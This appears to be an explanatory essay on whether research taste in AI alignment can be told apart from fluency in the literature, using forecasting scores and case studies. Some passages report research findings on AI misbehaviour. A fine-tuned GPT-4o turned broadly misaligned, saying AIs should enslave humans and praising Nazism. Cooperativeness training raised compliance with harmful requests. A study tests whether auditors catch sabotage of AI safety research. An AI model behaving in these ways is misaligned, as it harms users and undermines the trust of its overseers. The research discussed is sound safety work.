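# Can research taste in AI alignment be told apart from fluency in the literature?

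## What research taste and literature fluency are

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to check that they do. Most alignment researchers work within an agenda, a research programme that a group pursues over years towards one aim. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for instance, try to understand a neural network by breaking its internal computations into parts. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says this agenda grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, such as having two models debate in front of a judge. Groups with different agendas compete for people and money, and they sometimes change direction after years of work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda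 described how his team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work it can test on measurable tasks.

Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which agendas to pursue and which experiments to run within them. They hire, fund and follow one another partly on the basis of this skill. But a person who has read all the papers and talks well about them can appear to have it too.

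### Definitions of taste

*Two rules for good research taste*, a blog essay on machine learning, traces the phrase "research taste" to a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu, the earliest use its writer could quickly find. *Research Taste*, a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah, who used to lead OpenAI's interpretability team, defined it more plainly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems.

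In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah divided being a good researcher into taste and technique. Technique is execution, such as training models and writing good code, the machine-learning equivalent of a chemist's skill with a pipette. Taste is choosing which problem to work on and how to attack it. Olah compared research to a market in ideas. A researcher can work on what everyone already thinks is important, which produces useful results a little sooner, or try to beat the market by finding an idea that the community undervalues. He bet that people can understand neural networks with enough effort, at a time when most of his colleagues were not making that bet.

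Nanda (2025), in *My research process*, uses "taste" more broadly, for the judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as which problem to take on, which odd result to investigate, whether an experiment will distinguish two hypotheses, or which finding to emphasize in the write-up. He sorts these decisions by how soon the researcher learns whether they were right. Tactical taste is judgment about decisions such as the design of a single experiment, where feedback takes minutes to days. Strategic taste is judgment about which problem or direction to pursue, where feedback can take months or years. For example, whether to spend two years on sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's internal activity into many simpler features that people try to interpret) is a strategic question, while which part of the model to try one on first is a tactical question.

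The broad definition of taste includes some knowledge of the literature. Nanda lists a "conceptual framework" as one ingredient of taste. He means deep knowledge of the domain, including its key results and standard techniques, much of which is in published papers. Olah instead calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes", meaning that every researcher needs it to have any taste, so it gives no one an advantage. If knowledge of the literature is part of taste, it makes little sense to ask whether someone has taste or only knows the literature. For the question to have an answer, taste has to mean skill at choosing research questions and experiments that turn out well, beyond what knowledge of published work alone would give. Olah's market analogy implies the same definition, because knowing the price isn't enough to beat a market.

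Literature fluency means knowing a field's papers, vocabulary and accepted opinions well enough to discuss them as an insider would. It is an accomplishment that takes years. The best evidence on how much a person can do with fluency alone comes from physics.

### The sociologist among the physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he told Times Higher Education for *Expert opinions*. He and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to do a specialty's work contributory expertise. They call command of its spoken language interactional expertise, which people acquire through long conversation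 with those who do the work. *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World, equates interactional expertise with fluency.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins describes a test of his own fluency. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which a second physicist from the field and Collins each answered by email. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read the paired answers with the names removed. They knew that one respondent was Collins and had to say which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

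That test involved only one sociologist, one opponent and nine judges, so its result is weak evidence by itself. In 2015 Collins ran a larger version, partly to find out how much he had forgotten. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers then graded the 72 shuffled answers from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum of 32 points a person. The markers included four gravitational-wave physicists, two social scientists who knew the project, two who did not, and Collins himself.

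| Who answered | Specialists' marks | Informed social scientists' marks | Other social scientists' marks | Collins's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists again put Collins close to their own colleagues. They put the neighbouring physicists far below him, barely ahead of the social scientists, even though the best of those physicists had learned about the subject from seminars, papers he had read for review committees and popular articles. A technical conversation with a specialist can therefore screen out casual readers and even scientists from neighbouring fields, but it did not screen out an outsider who had spent a decade in the specialists' company. The third column shows that everyone sounded about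 equally expert to the social scientists with no connection to the project, which is worrying for funders who don't know the field.

Contributory expertise is closer to what Olah calls technique than to taste. A physicist can build superb mirrors for a detector that nobody should have funded, and a manager who builds nothing might be good at choosing which detector to fund. Collins would also object to the conclusion that he had fluency and the physicists had taste. He thinks interactional expertise is enough for reasonable technical judgments, and points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in much the same position as he was. Taste is a third ability, and none of his questions measured it. One example was how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity, which physicists could answer from what they already knew. Nobody had to predict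 which project would work out and then wait for the result.

Reading alone gives an outsider less than Collins had. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) uses "primary source knowledge" to mean what an outsider can learn from the journals without joining the community. Its example of what such an outsider would miss is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of gravitational-wave detection, and a co-author. The paper looked respectable and, if right, was worth a Nobel Prize. But Weber's detection claims had lost credibility about twenty years earlier, and when Collins asked around the field he found nobody who had read the paper. The software that the preprint server arXiv uses to screen submissions did not flag it, although in one year that software had caught 88% of the physics papers arXiv's moderators rejected, excluding those it could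 not process.

An insider can glance at a paper and say, correctly as far as the field is concerned, that it is not worth anyone's time. Collins calls this ability domain-specific discrimination, and it looks a lot like taste. But Collins and colleagues say they are discussing a paper's credibility within the community, not whether its claims are true. A person who has absorbed the community's opinion of every line of work will be right exactly as often as the community is. That knowledge is probably easier to acquire in alignment research than it was in gravitational-wave physics, because so much of the field's arguing happens in public posts and comment threads rather than in private conversation.

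### When intuition deserves trust

Whether taste can exist in a field depends on what people can learn from working in it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing that expert intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition went right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a similar consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

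Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, using signs they could not at first put into words. Long-range political forecasters do not meet both conditions, and when Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts for fifteen years, he found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can still develop skill when outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players learn to recognise favourable bets despite the luck involved, because the odds are stable and they play many hands.

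The tactical side of alignment research meets this standard fairly well. Suppose an interpretability researcher expects that switching off one component of a model will destroy a certain behaviour. She can test this today, on a model that will behave the same way tomorrow, and she can run several hundred such experiments a year. She has to interpret the results carefully, since an effect can have more than one cause, but she can quickly compare what she expected with what happened.

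Much alignment work falls between the single experiment and the whole agenda, and it is harder to place. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment tasks by properties that include how easily the output can be verified and how fast feedback comes. He does this to forecast which tasks AI will take over, but the sorting is useful here too because those two properties are much of what a human learner needs. Running a known method from a specification is at the easy end. Turning a vague worry into a precise question is harder. An example is defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that behaves well in training while holding other aims) exactly enough that a test for it would test the right thing. Africa reports that three of his team's five agendas had not found the right precise questions. A researcher who picks a poor definition may get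 clean experimental results for a year before anyone notices. Africa puts strategic judgment, such as deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing, at the hard end.

Strategic judgment fails the feedback condition badly. Olah notes that testing a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year that reflect on their taste. At three a year, that is thirty in a decade. By comparison, Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that becoming a chess master takes 10,000 hours of practice, and a chess player learns who won at the end of every game. Many of the researcher's thirty results will also be hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail through bad execution. If an agenda is meant to make future AI systems safe, the result that would show whether it was a good choice may be many years away.

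It is harder to say whether strategic choices in alignment meet the condition of regularity. If certain features of a research direction reliably go with later success, choosing a direction is like poker, and a patient person could learn it with enough hands. But it is more like forecasting politics if success depends mostly on what the next generation of models is like, and then long experience will produce confidence without skill. Models do change fast, which counts against regularity, but some habits, such as preferring experiments that could prove the idea wrong, might help under almost any circumstances.

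Worse, feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where this happens, and give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen when a respected researcher calls a direction promising. Students and funders move into it, papers and citations follow, and the direction now looks like a success. Citations and peers' approval are proxy outcomes, measurable things that stand in for the results people care about, and in this case the prediction helped produce them.

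A good tactical record may not carry over to strategy either. Kahneman and Klein hold that expertise is usually "fractionated". For example, auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable can be poor at detecting fraud, and both they and onlookers have trouble seeing where the skill stops. Nanda leans the other way. He defines taste broadly because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so improving at one part of research tends to help with the rest. The disagreement matters in practice because tactical choices are the only ones anybody can score in a reasonable time.

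### Why people mistake one for the other

People acquire taste and fluency together, often from the same conversations. Olah advises someone short of research knowledge to help with another person's project, which teaches the vocabulary and the judgment at once. *My research process* recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, then studying the wrong predictions. This is sensible advice for a student whose own projects take months to produce results, but it trains the student to predict the mentor. A student may pick up some taste from a mentor who has it, but will pick up the accepted opinions of a particular circle from a mentor who has only those, and will grow equally confident in both cases.

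The people who judge taste are fluent themselves, and they tend to judge it by talking. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas and having a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, though he admits that the rating is a quick substitute for running the experiments. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores AI models on agreement with researchers' preferences among safety proposals, and the training programme MATS has tried a work test for taste on its applicants. Peer judgment is also the most common way of identifying experts in Klein's branch of psychology, but there colleagues have seen the results of each other's decisions. Firefighters who say that a blaze would have spread less under a different captain, for example, have seen how far blazes spread under both. Kahneman and Klein accept a consensus about who is an expert only where there is evidence that it reflects objective success, and such evidence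 is scarce for strategic choices in alignment.

Christian Szegedy, in a comment that Olah reprints, said that most of his errors came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people whose useless-sounding ideas really were useless do not get asked for advice. Olah also tells researchers to question the taste of their collaborators and advisers, since they likely got their own taste from them. If two members of one research group agree about what is promising, their judgments may therefore not be independent.

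Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, so evidence that is both "redundant and flimsy" can leave them too sure, and others too ready to believe them. A well-read person is in this position, because fifty papers from one school of thought are consistent with each other. Nanda has seen the result in people he mentors, and says that researchers generally become convinced of their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct. Reputation only partly corrects for this, because it reflects timing as well as judgment. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had done so much so early in his career, he said that it was mostly luck, and that someone who joins a small field just before it grows can very quickly become one of its most experienced people.

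### What depends on the difference

If what people call taste is mostly fluency, newcomers can get it from a reading list and a year of good conversation, and training programmes should provide those. If taste is a separate skill, newcomers need to do many small projects, recording what they expect to find and honestly reporting the results, which takes far more of a mentor's time.

Funders face a similar choice with more money at stake. Africa argues that as AI takes over the execution of experiments, choosing good research directions becomes more valuable, so the field should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest heavily in "high-taste researchers". He has low confidence in his advice to hire many of them. To follow it, funders would need a way to identify these researchers, and grant-makers who rely on interviews will select people who interview well, who may not have good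 taste.

Forecasters of automated AI research, which includes alignment but is much broader, go further and treat taste as a quantity. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* includes an estimate that the first AI to outdo the best human programmers will also have research taste at or above the 50th percentile of researchers at the leading companies, which assumes those researchers can be ranked by taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines taste as skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, so better taste yields more value from each experiment. The modellers expect better taste to be the main cause if AI systems start improving themselves at an accelerating rate. One of their milestones is a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human researcher at a company is twice that person's lead over the median researcher there.

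Much then depends on how large the gap in taste is and how it grows. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The superintelligent researcher would be six standard deviations higher still, or nine above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, its experiments are worth 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median researcher's. In the model, taste multiplies at roughly this rate within the human range, but it has a ceiling, so its growth slows well above that range.

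The support for that assumption is a survey of 12 people. The modellers used the answers to compare how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top of the field with how much it rises between the median and the top. If taste multiplied by the same factor with each standard deviation, the ratio would be 1. The median answer was 1.01 assuming a field of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming a field of 100. The modellers advise treating this result with great caution. The sample is small, and the respondents gave their impressions of how far apart researchers are, with no record of whose choices had turned out well. Any fluency they mistook for taste would therefore have been included in their estimates.

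## Scoring alignment researchers' predictions of experimental results

Written forecasts are better evidence of taste than the impressions in the AI Futures Project's survey, because anyone can check the forecasts against the results. Most experiments finish within months, so forecasts of their results mainly test tactical taste and are weaker evidence of how well a researcher chooses an agenda.

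Forecasting results and choosing experiments are different skills. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts, treats forecasting as a means to taste. A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment, and can use the compute for experiments whose results are uncertain. A good forecaster might still pick dull experiments, but it would be odd for someone who can tell which experiments are worth running to have no idea how they would come out.

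### Brier scores and skill scores

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. For N forecasts, with probabilities p and outcomes o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

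Forecasters minimize their expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p = q. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the forecaster can't reduce.

A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who gives 99% to a hundred near-certainties will have a superb score and no unusual knowledge. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a baseline:

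Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

On a skill score, a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Anyone who has read the papers can easily beat random guessing, so a test of research taste should use a fluency baseline, which is the score reached by a rule, person or model that uses only published knowledge.

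Two different abilities contribute to a Brier score. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Someone who knows only that 30% of a field's experiments succeed, and says 30% every time, is well calibrated but cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one. If we group forecasts by their stated probability, the score splits exactly:

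Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the observed frequency of its events. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

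The same distinction applies to forecasts of quantities, and people can have one ability without the other. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers forecast how long each of their tasks would take with and without AI tools. On average, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Their forecasts for individual tasks with AI still correlated at 0.64 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Machine learning experts (54) and economists (34) also forecast the average effect. They predicted time savings of 38% and 39% respectively, so the machine learning experts were barely more accurate than the economists.

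*SciPredict* (2026) found nearly the reverse among experts in the natural sciences, whose predictions were usually wrong but who could tell which ones were likely to be right. They predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but their accuracy was 80% on questions they had marked as feasible to predict and 5% on those they had marked as infeasible.

Discrimination is closer than calibration to what people mean by taste. A researcher whose probabilities are all 20 points too high will still rank five candidate experiments correctly and run the best one. Calibration matters more to a funder, who has to decide whether that experiment is worth paying for.

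### Casper's ten forecasts

On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He knew the field well and had criticized it in a long series of posts, arguing that interpretability tools were struggling to be useful to engineers. Anthropic published the paper later that month, and Casper judged that the first three things on his list had happened and the other seven had not. His list and explanations appear in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

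| What the paper would contain | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Researchers pick features that look interpretable, turn them up or down, and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
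| 4. Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard cheap methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 5. Evidence that a model running with its autoencoder does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which could remove hidden harmful abilities | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
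| 8. Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies it was never trained to detect | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9. Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Arbitrary edits to the model, rather than ones chosen by looking at features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.2226, so Casper's Brier score is 0.022. A forecaster who knew in advance that three of the ten items would happen, and gave every item 30%, would have scored 0.21. Against this baseline Casper has a skill score of 0.89, and so appears to have an excellent feel for the field.

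But fluency alone would have beaten Casper on these ten questions. After the third item, he remarked that all three had happened in the interpretability literature before, "so I expect them". None of them would show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques on practical problems, and he thought Anthropic was less likely to show that. A fluent reader could turn his remark into a rule that gives 90% to anything the field has done before and 10% to everything else. The rule misses by 0.1 on every item, so it scores 0.010. Casper's skill score relative to this rule is about −1.2.

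That comparison is partly unfair to Casper, because nobody wrote the rule down in May 2024 and anyone who picks 90 and 10 today already knows the answers. The rule also relies on his own sorting of the items into things the field had done and things it had not, which may itself take some expertise. With 80 and 20, the rule would score 0.040, which is worse than his score. It does better than him only if its numbers are more extreme than about 85 and 15.

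The ranking also depends on how one reads the third item. Casper counted Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features as a demonstration of a useful type of task. A stricter judge could say that finding such features is not yet a task anyone needs done. Then Casper's squared gap on the item rises from 0.04 to 0.64, and his Brier score becomes 0.082. The rule gave the item a higher probability, so its score rises more, to 0.090, which puts Casper slightly ahead.

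Item 6 is also debatable. One reader asked Casper whether the paper's experiments in steering the model already counted as a practical task. He replied that they were good, and part of the reason he had accepted item 3, but that Anthropic had not shown them to be competitive with other methods. If item 6 had counted as a success along with the first three, he would have scored 0.072 and the rule 0.090. Casper made both rulings himself, and both went the way he had forecast. He may well have been right each time, but forecasters shouldn't judge their own predictions when one item can decide who wins.

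Separating calibration from discrimination shows how little we can learn from the ten items. Casper and the rule both gave every item that happened a higher probability than every item that did not, so both discriminated perfectly. Discrimination, which is subtracted from uncertainty in the score, is 0.21, and uncertainty is also 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This leaves only calibration error in either score, and ten forecasts are far too few to measure calibration. If Casper's probabilities had been exactly right, his expected score would have been the average of q(1 − q), or 0.104. His actual score was much better because all ten items turned out the way he thought more likely. With those probabilities, and assuming the items are independent, this happens about one time in four.

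Only the predictions where Casper went beyond the rule could have given evidence of taste. For example, he gave item 6 five times the probability of item 7, although both would have been new. If Anthropic had managed item 6 and none of the other new things, he would have known something the rule didn't capture. None of the seven happened, so the results didn't test his ordering of them.

Casper also used the forecasts to grade the paper. For each item he had given probability p, the paper scored 1 − p points if it did the item and −p if it did not. The first three items added 0.26 points and the other seven subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This total equals the number of things that happened (3) minus the number he expected (3.74, the sum of his probabilities). He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

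The grade compares the paper with one person's expectations and doesn't measure how well that person forecasts. Someone who had given 0% to everything would have awarded the same paper 3 points. The shortfall of 0.74 is also small. If the items are independent, Casper's own probabilities imply a standard deviation of about one item, so a paper exactly as good as he expected would often have fallen that far below zero. His complaint that Anthropic had not compared its methods with alternatives is reasonable, but it rests on what the paper contained, and the grade adds no support for it.

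The Manifold question was whether anyone would have publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by May 26, 2025, on a model about as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a Yes required five more. Traders put the chance at 16% at one point, and the question resolved No after its creator gave people a few days to argue otherwise. This mildly supports Casper's low probabilities, but the question would have resolved No if anywhere from zero to four of the other seven had happened that year. If someone had judged those seven separately, the results could have tested his ordering.

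Soon after his first round of forecasts, Casper published eight more about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with probabilities adding up to 1.65. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that if the team got a good result on any one of the eight, it would probably write a paper about that alone, so the forecasts would depend on how researchers divided their work into papers. The team member recommended forecasting what would happen by a given date instead. Casper replied that 1.65 did match his expectations, but he called the objection a good point and promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well.

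Casper was more hopeful about sparse autoencoders than about the paper. When a forecasting market gave a 63% chance that they would beat other methods on a practical task within a year, he thought the figure was too low. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) recounts that in 2025 they failed to beat simple baselines in two large evaluations and Google DeepMind gave them a lower priority. Those evaluations do not rule out success on another task. Still, his Brier score of 0.022 was little evidence that he could also foresee the technique's prospects.

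### The emergent misalignment survey

Casper at least made his predictions beforehand. Far more people say afterwards that they expected a result, and many of them sincerely believe it. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. Those fluent in the literature may be especially prone to it, because someone who has read hundreds of papers can nearly always recall one that seems to imply the result.

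Researchers had an unusual chance to check for this bias in early 2025, with a result about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to give bad answers to questions unrelated to code, saying that AIs should enslave humans, offering harmful advice and praising Nazi ideology. The team called this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

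Before releasing its first paper on emergent misalignment in February 2025, Owain Evans's team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. Respondents read a long list that mixed the team's real findings with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans, who supervised the project, said when he announced the paper that respondents had found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. He later described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey" in which people did not expect the result. He did not give the number of respondents or their ratings either time.

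Mixing real results with invented ones keeps respondents from guessing which are real. If a colleague describes a single strange result and asks whether it is surprising, the respondent can guess that it happened, since few people would bother to ask about an experiment in which nothing did. When someone wrote online that broad misalignment was a fairly straightforward consequence of the training, Evans replied that researchers surveyed in advance had not expected it. The critic answered that he disagreed with those researchers in this case, which may be true, but he had no forecast to support his claim.

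Another commentator had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was right, but said he was still surprised. His prediction deserves only a little credit, because it would have been equally right if the model had become rude or started refusing harmless requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states in its supplement that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that implied it.

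Alignment researchers could do badly on this survey and still be good at predicting most experiments. The team ran the survey because they already had a striking result, and striking results are mostly ones that people failed to predict. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts 90 experiments out of 100, and her colleagues survey her only about the ten that surprised everybody. Her record will show ten failures and no successes. To learn how often researchers are right, someone has to ask them about ordinary experiments as well.

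A summary of the whole group also doesn't show how its members differ. The team could have measured how well each respondent could tell real results from invented ones by counting how often they rated a real result as less surprising than an invented one. A few people might have done well, and the team could then have compared them with well-read outsiders who took the same survey. Even so, several findings from one paper are not independent tests, because a respondent who guessed the general idea would get most of them right.

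The discovery of emergent misalignment also shows a kind of taste that forecasting does not measure. Jan Betley has said that the team first trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project, on whether models can describe the behaviour they have learned. The team asked those models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models rated themselves much lower than expected. The team then decided to find out whether the ratings were accurate. They could find emergent misalignment without predicting it, but someone had to notice the low ratings and think them worth several weeks of work. Nanda counts choosing which odd result to investigate as part of taste, and a researcher could be very good at this while scoring no better than average on Evans's list.

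### Forecasts made before the results were known

A team can avoid the selection problem by writing down predictions throughout a project, before anyone knows which results will be interesting. Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer tried this in 2023. They studied a neural network that another group had trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, and they asked what the network would do when it was somewhere else. They worked from shard theory, the view that a trained system has several drives that different situations trigger, rather than one overall goal. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner explained that the team members had recorded their predictions individually to guard against hindsight bias. He invited readers to post their own probabilities before seeing the results, and promised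 to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports a mixed record for the team's predictions. They predicted that the network would be more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for path length, and an analysis of 8,000 mazes found this effect. They also expected it to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork in its path was far from the top right corner, but the analysis found the opposite, which they could not fully explain. Turner guessed correctly that changing one internal value would move the mouse around the maze, but "in a fit of passion" he ran the test before recording a prediction. He and his colleagues deserve credit for saying so, because people rarely admit which of their successful hunches they never wrote down. Such hunches probably account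 for much of the typical reputation for taste.

The readers' forecasts are hard to score. One question was whether the team could easily steer the network to a range of places in the maze by editing at most 0.01% of its internal values by hand. The first reader gave this 15% and the second 35%. The team then found that editing a single value, out of tens of thousands, could draw the mouse to a nearby target, reliably towards the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. The first reader scores 0.72 and the second 0.42 if that counts as a success, or 0.02 and 0.12 if it doesn't. The first reader's version of the question also required the method to work in at least 75% of random mazes, which the second reader's did not, and the team had not measured how often it worked. The first reader had also talked with the team about the results beforehand, and warned that this might have spoiled the forecasts.

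A researcher's forecast can also change during a project. Turner at first gave a 60% chance that a similar method could quickly change what a language model values without retraining it. He lowered this to 35% on March 4, 2023, and raised it to 65% five days later after seeing more results. Both changes were sensible, but anyone scoring him has to decide beforehand which of the three forecasts to use, because he based the later ones on evidence that an outsider didn't have.

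In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the main findings of each of six AI safety experiments. Their 22 forecasts were often wrong. Nobody chose these experiments for having surprised people, so the result is better evidence than the emergent misalignment survey that experimental results are generally hard to predict, though it comes from only six experiments.

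*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that alignment experiments are not too irregular for anyone to predict, which might otherwise explain why researchers fail. It studies a question closely related to emergent misalignment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues took 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, trained models to show more of one trait, and measured how the others changed. Some side effects were unwelcome. For instance, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

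They then scored ways of predicting these side effects by the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, forecast the side effects from a description of the experiment, without seeing any results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35. Predictions based on results from the same training on other models had a correlation of 0.71. The side effects were therefore fairly consistent across models, and Claude predicted only part of that pattern from its general knowledge.

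Taste may be possible here, because this corner of alignment research seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, a regular environment. Someone who had spent a year training models and watching what else changed might absorb patterns that are not yet in any paper. Claude's correlation of 0.35 could serve as a fluency baseline for testing such a person. Hunter and colleagues did not include human forecasters, however, so we don't know whether experienced researchers would beat it. The correlation also measures only discrimination, so a forecaster could rank the side effects well and still be badly wrong about their size.

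Random variation in experimental results limits how accurate any forecaster can be. *TasteVal* ran 24 AI experiments nine times each, changing only the random seeds used in training, and got different scores. From this variation, it estimated that even an ideal forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211 on its scale. The q(1 − q) term in the Brier score reflects the same kind of unavoidable uncertainty. If a researcher's average error is only slightly above this minimum, someone with better taste could do only slightly better.

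Questions distinguish forecasters best when informed people disagree about the answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors estimated in advance how likely an AI agent was to meet the study's highest standard of success. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. If the agent failed, the most optimistic coauthor would score 0.90 and the two most pessimistic at most 0.01. If it succeeded, the optimist would score 0.0025 and the pessimists at least 0.81. This one question separates these coauthors more sharply than all ten of Casper's items separate him from the rule. But whoever scores best on a single question may have been lucky, and it would take many more such questions to find out.

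Few people have yet answered many questions of this kind about alignment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a year of predictions, but they concern what AI systems can do, not which safety experiments work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests predictions of which AI method will do better, again mostly outside alignment. Prediction markets on narrow alignment questions attract very little interest. Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* carefully specified how the question would be settled, but at one point it had two traders and a probability of 50%.

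## What it means for an alignment agenda to pay off

We can score a forecast of an experiment once the experiment has been run, but no single event shows whether an agenda has paid off. A researcher who spent 2024 improving sparse autoencoders can point to papers that cite her work or a company that uses the tool. A critic can answer that none of this has made an AI system safer, and both may be right. So before asking who chooses agendas well, we have to say which later result counts as the payoff. That choice affects whether we can tell taste from fluency, because a well-read person can easily predict some payoffs and a well-connected person can help bring them about.

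### Candidate payoffs

The times in this table are rough.

| Payoff | When it becomes visible | Who can judge it | What a fluent insider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | One to three years | Anyone who can count | Predict them from a topic's popularity; raise them by citing and praising the work |
| Follow-up work by other groups | Months to a few years | Researchers in the area | Predict it from what students and funders want; start it by suggesting projects |
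| Use by an AI developer | One to several years | The developer's staff, and outsiders if the company publishes | Predict it from conversations with staff; bring it about from inside the company |
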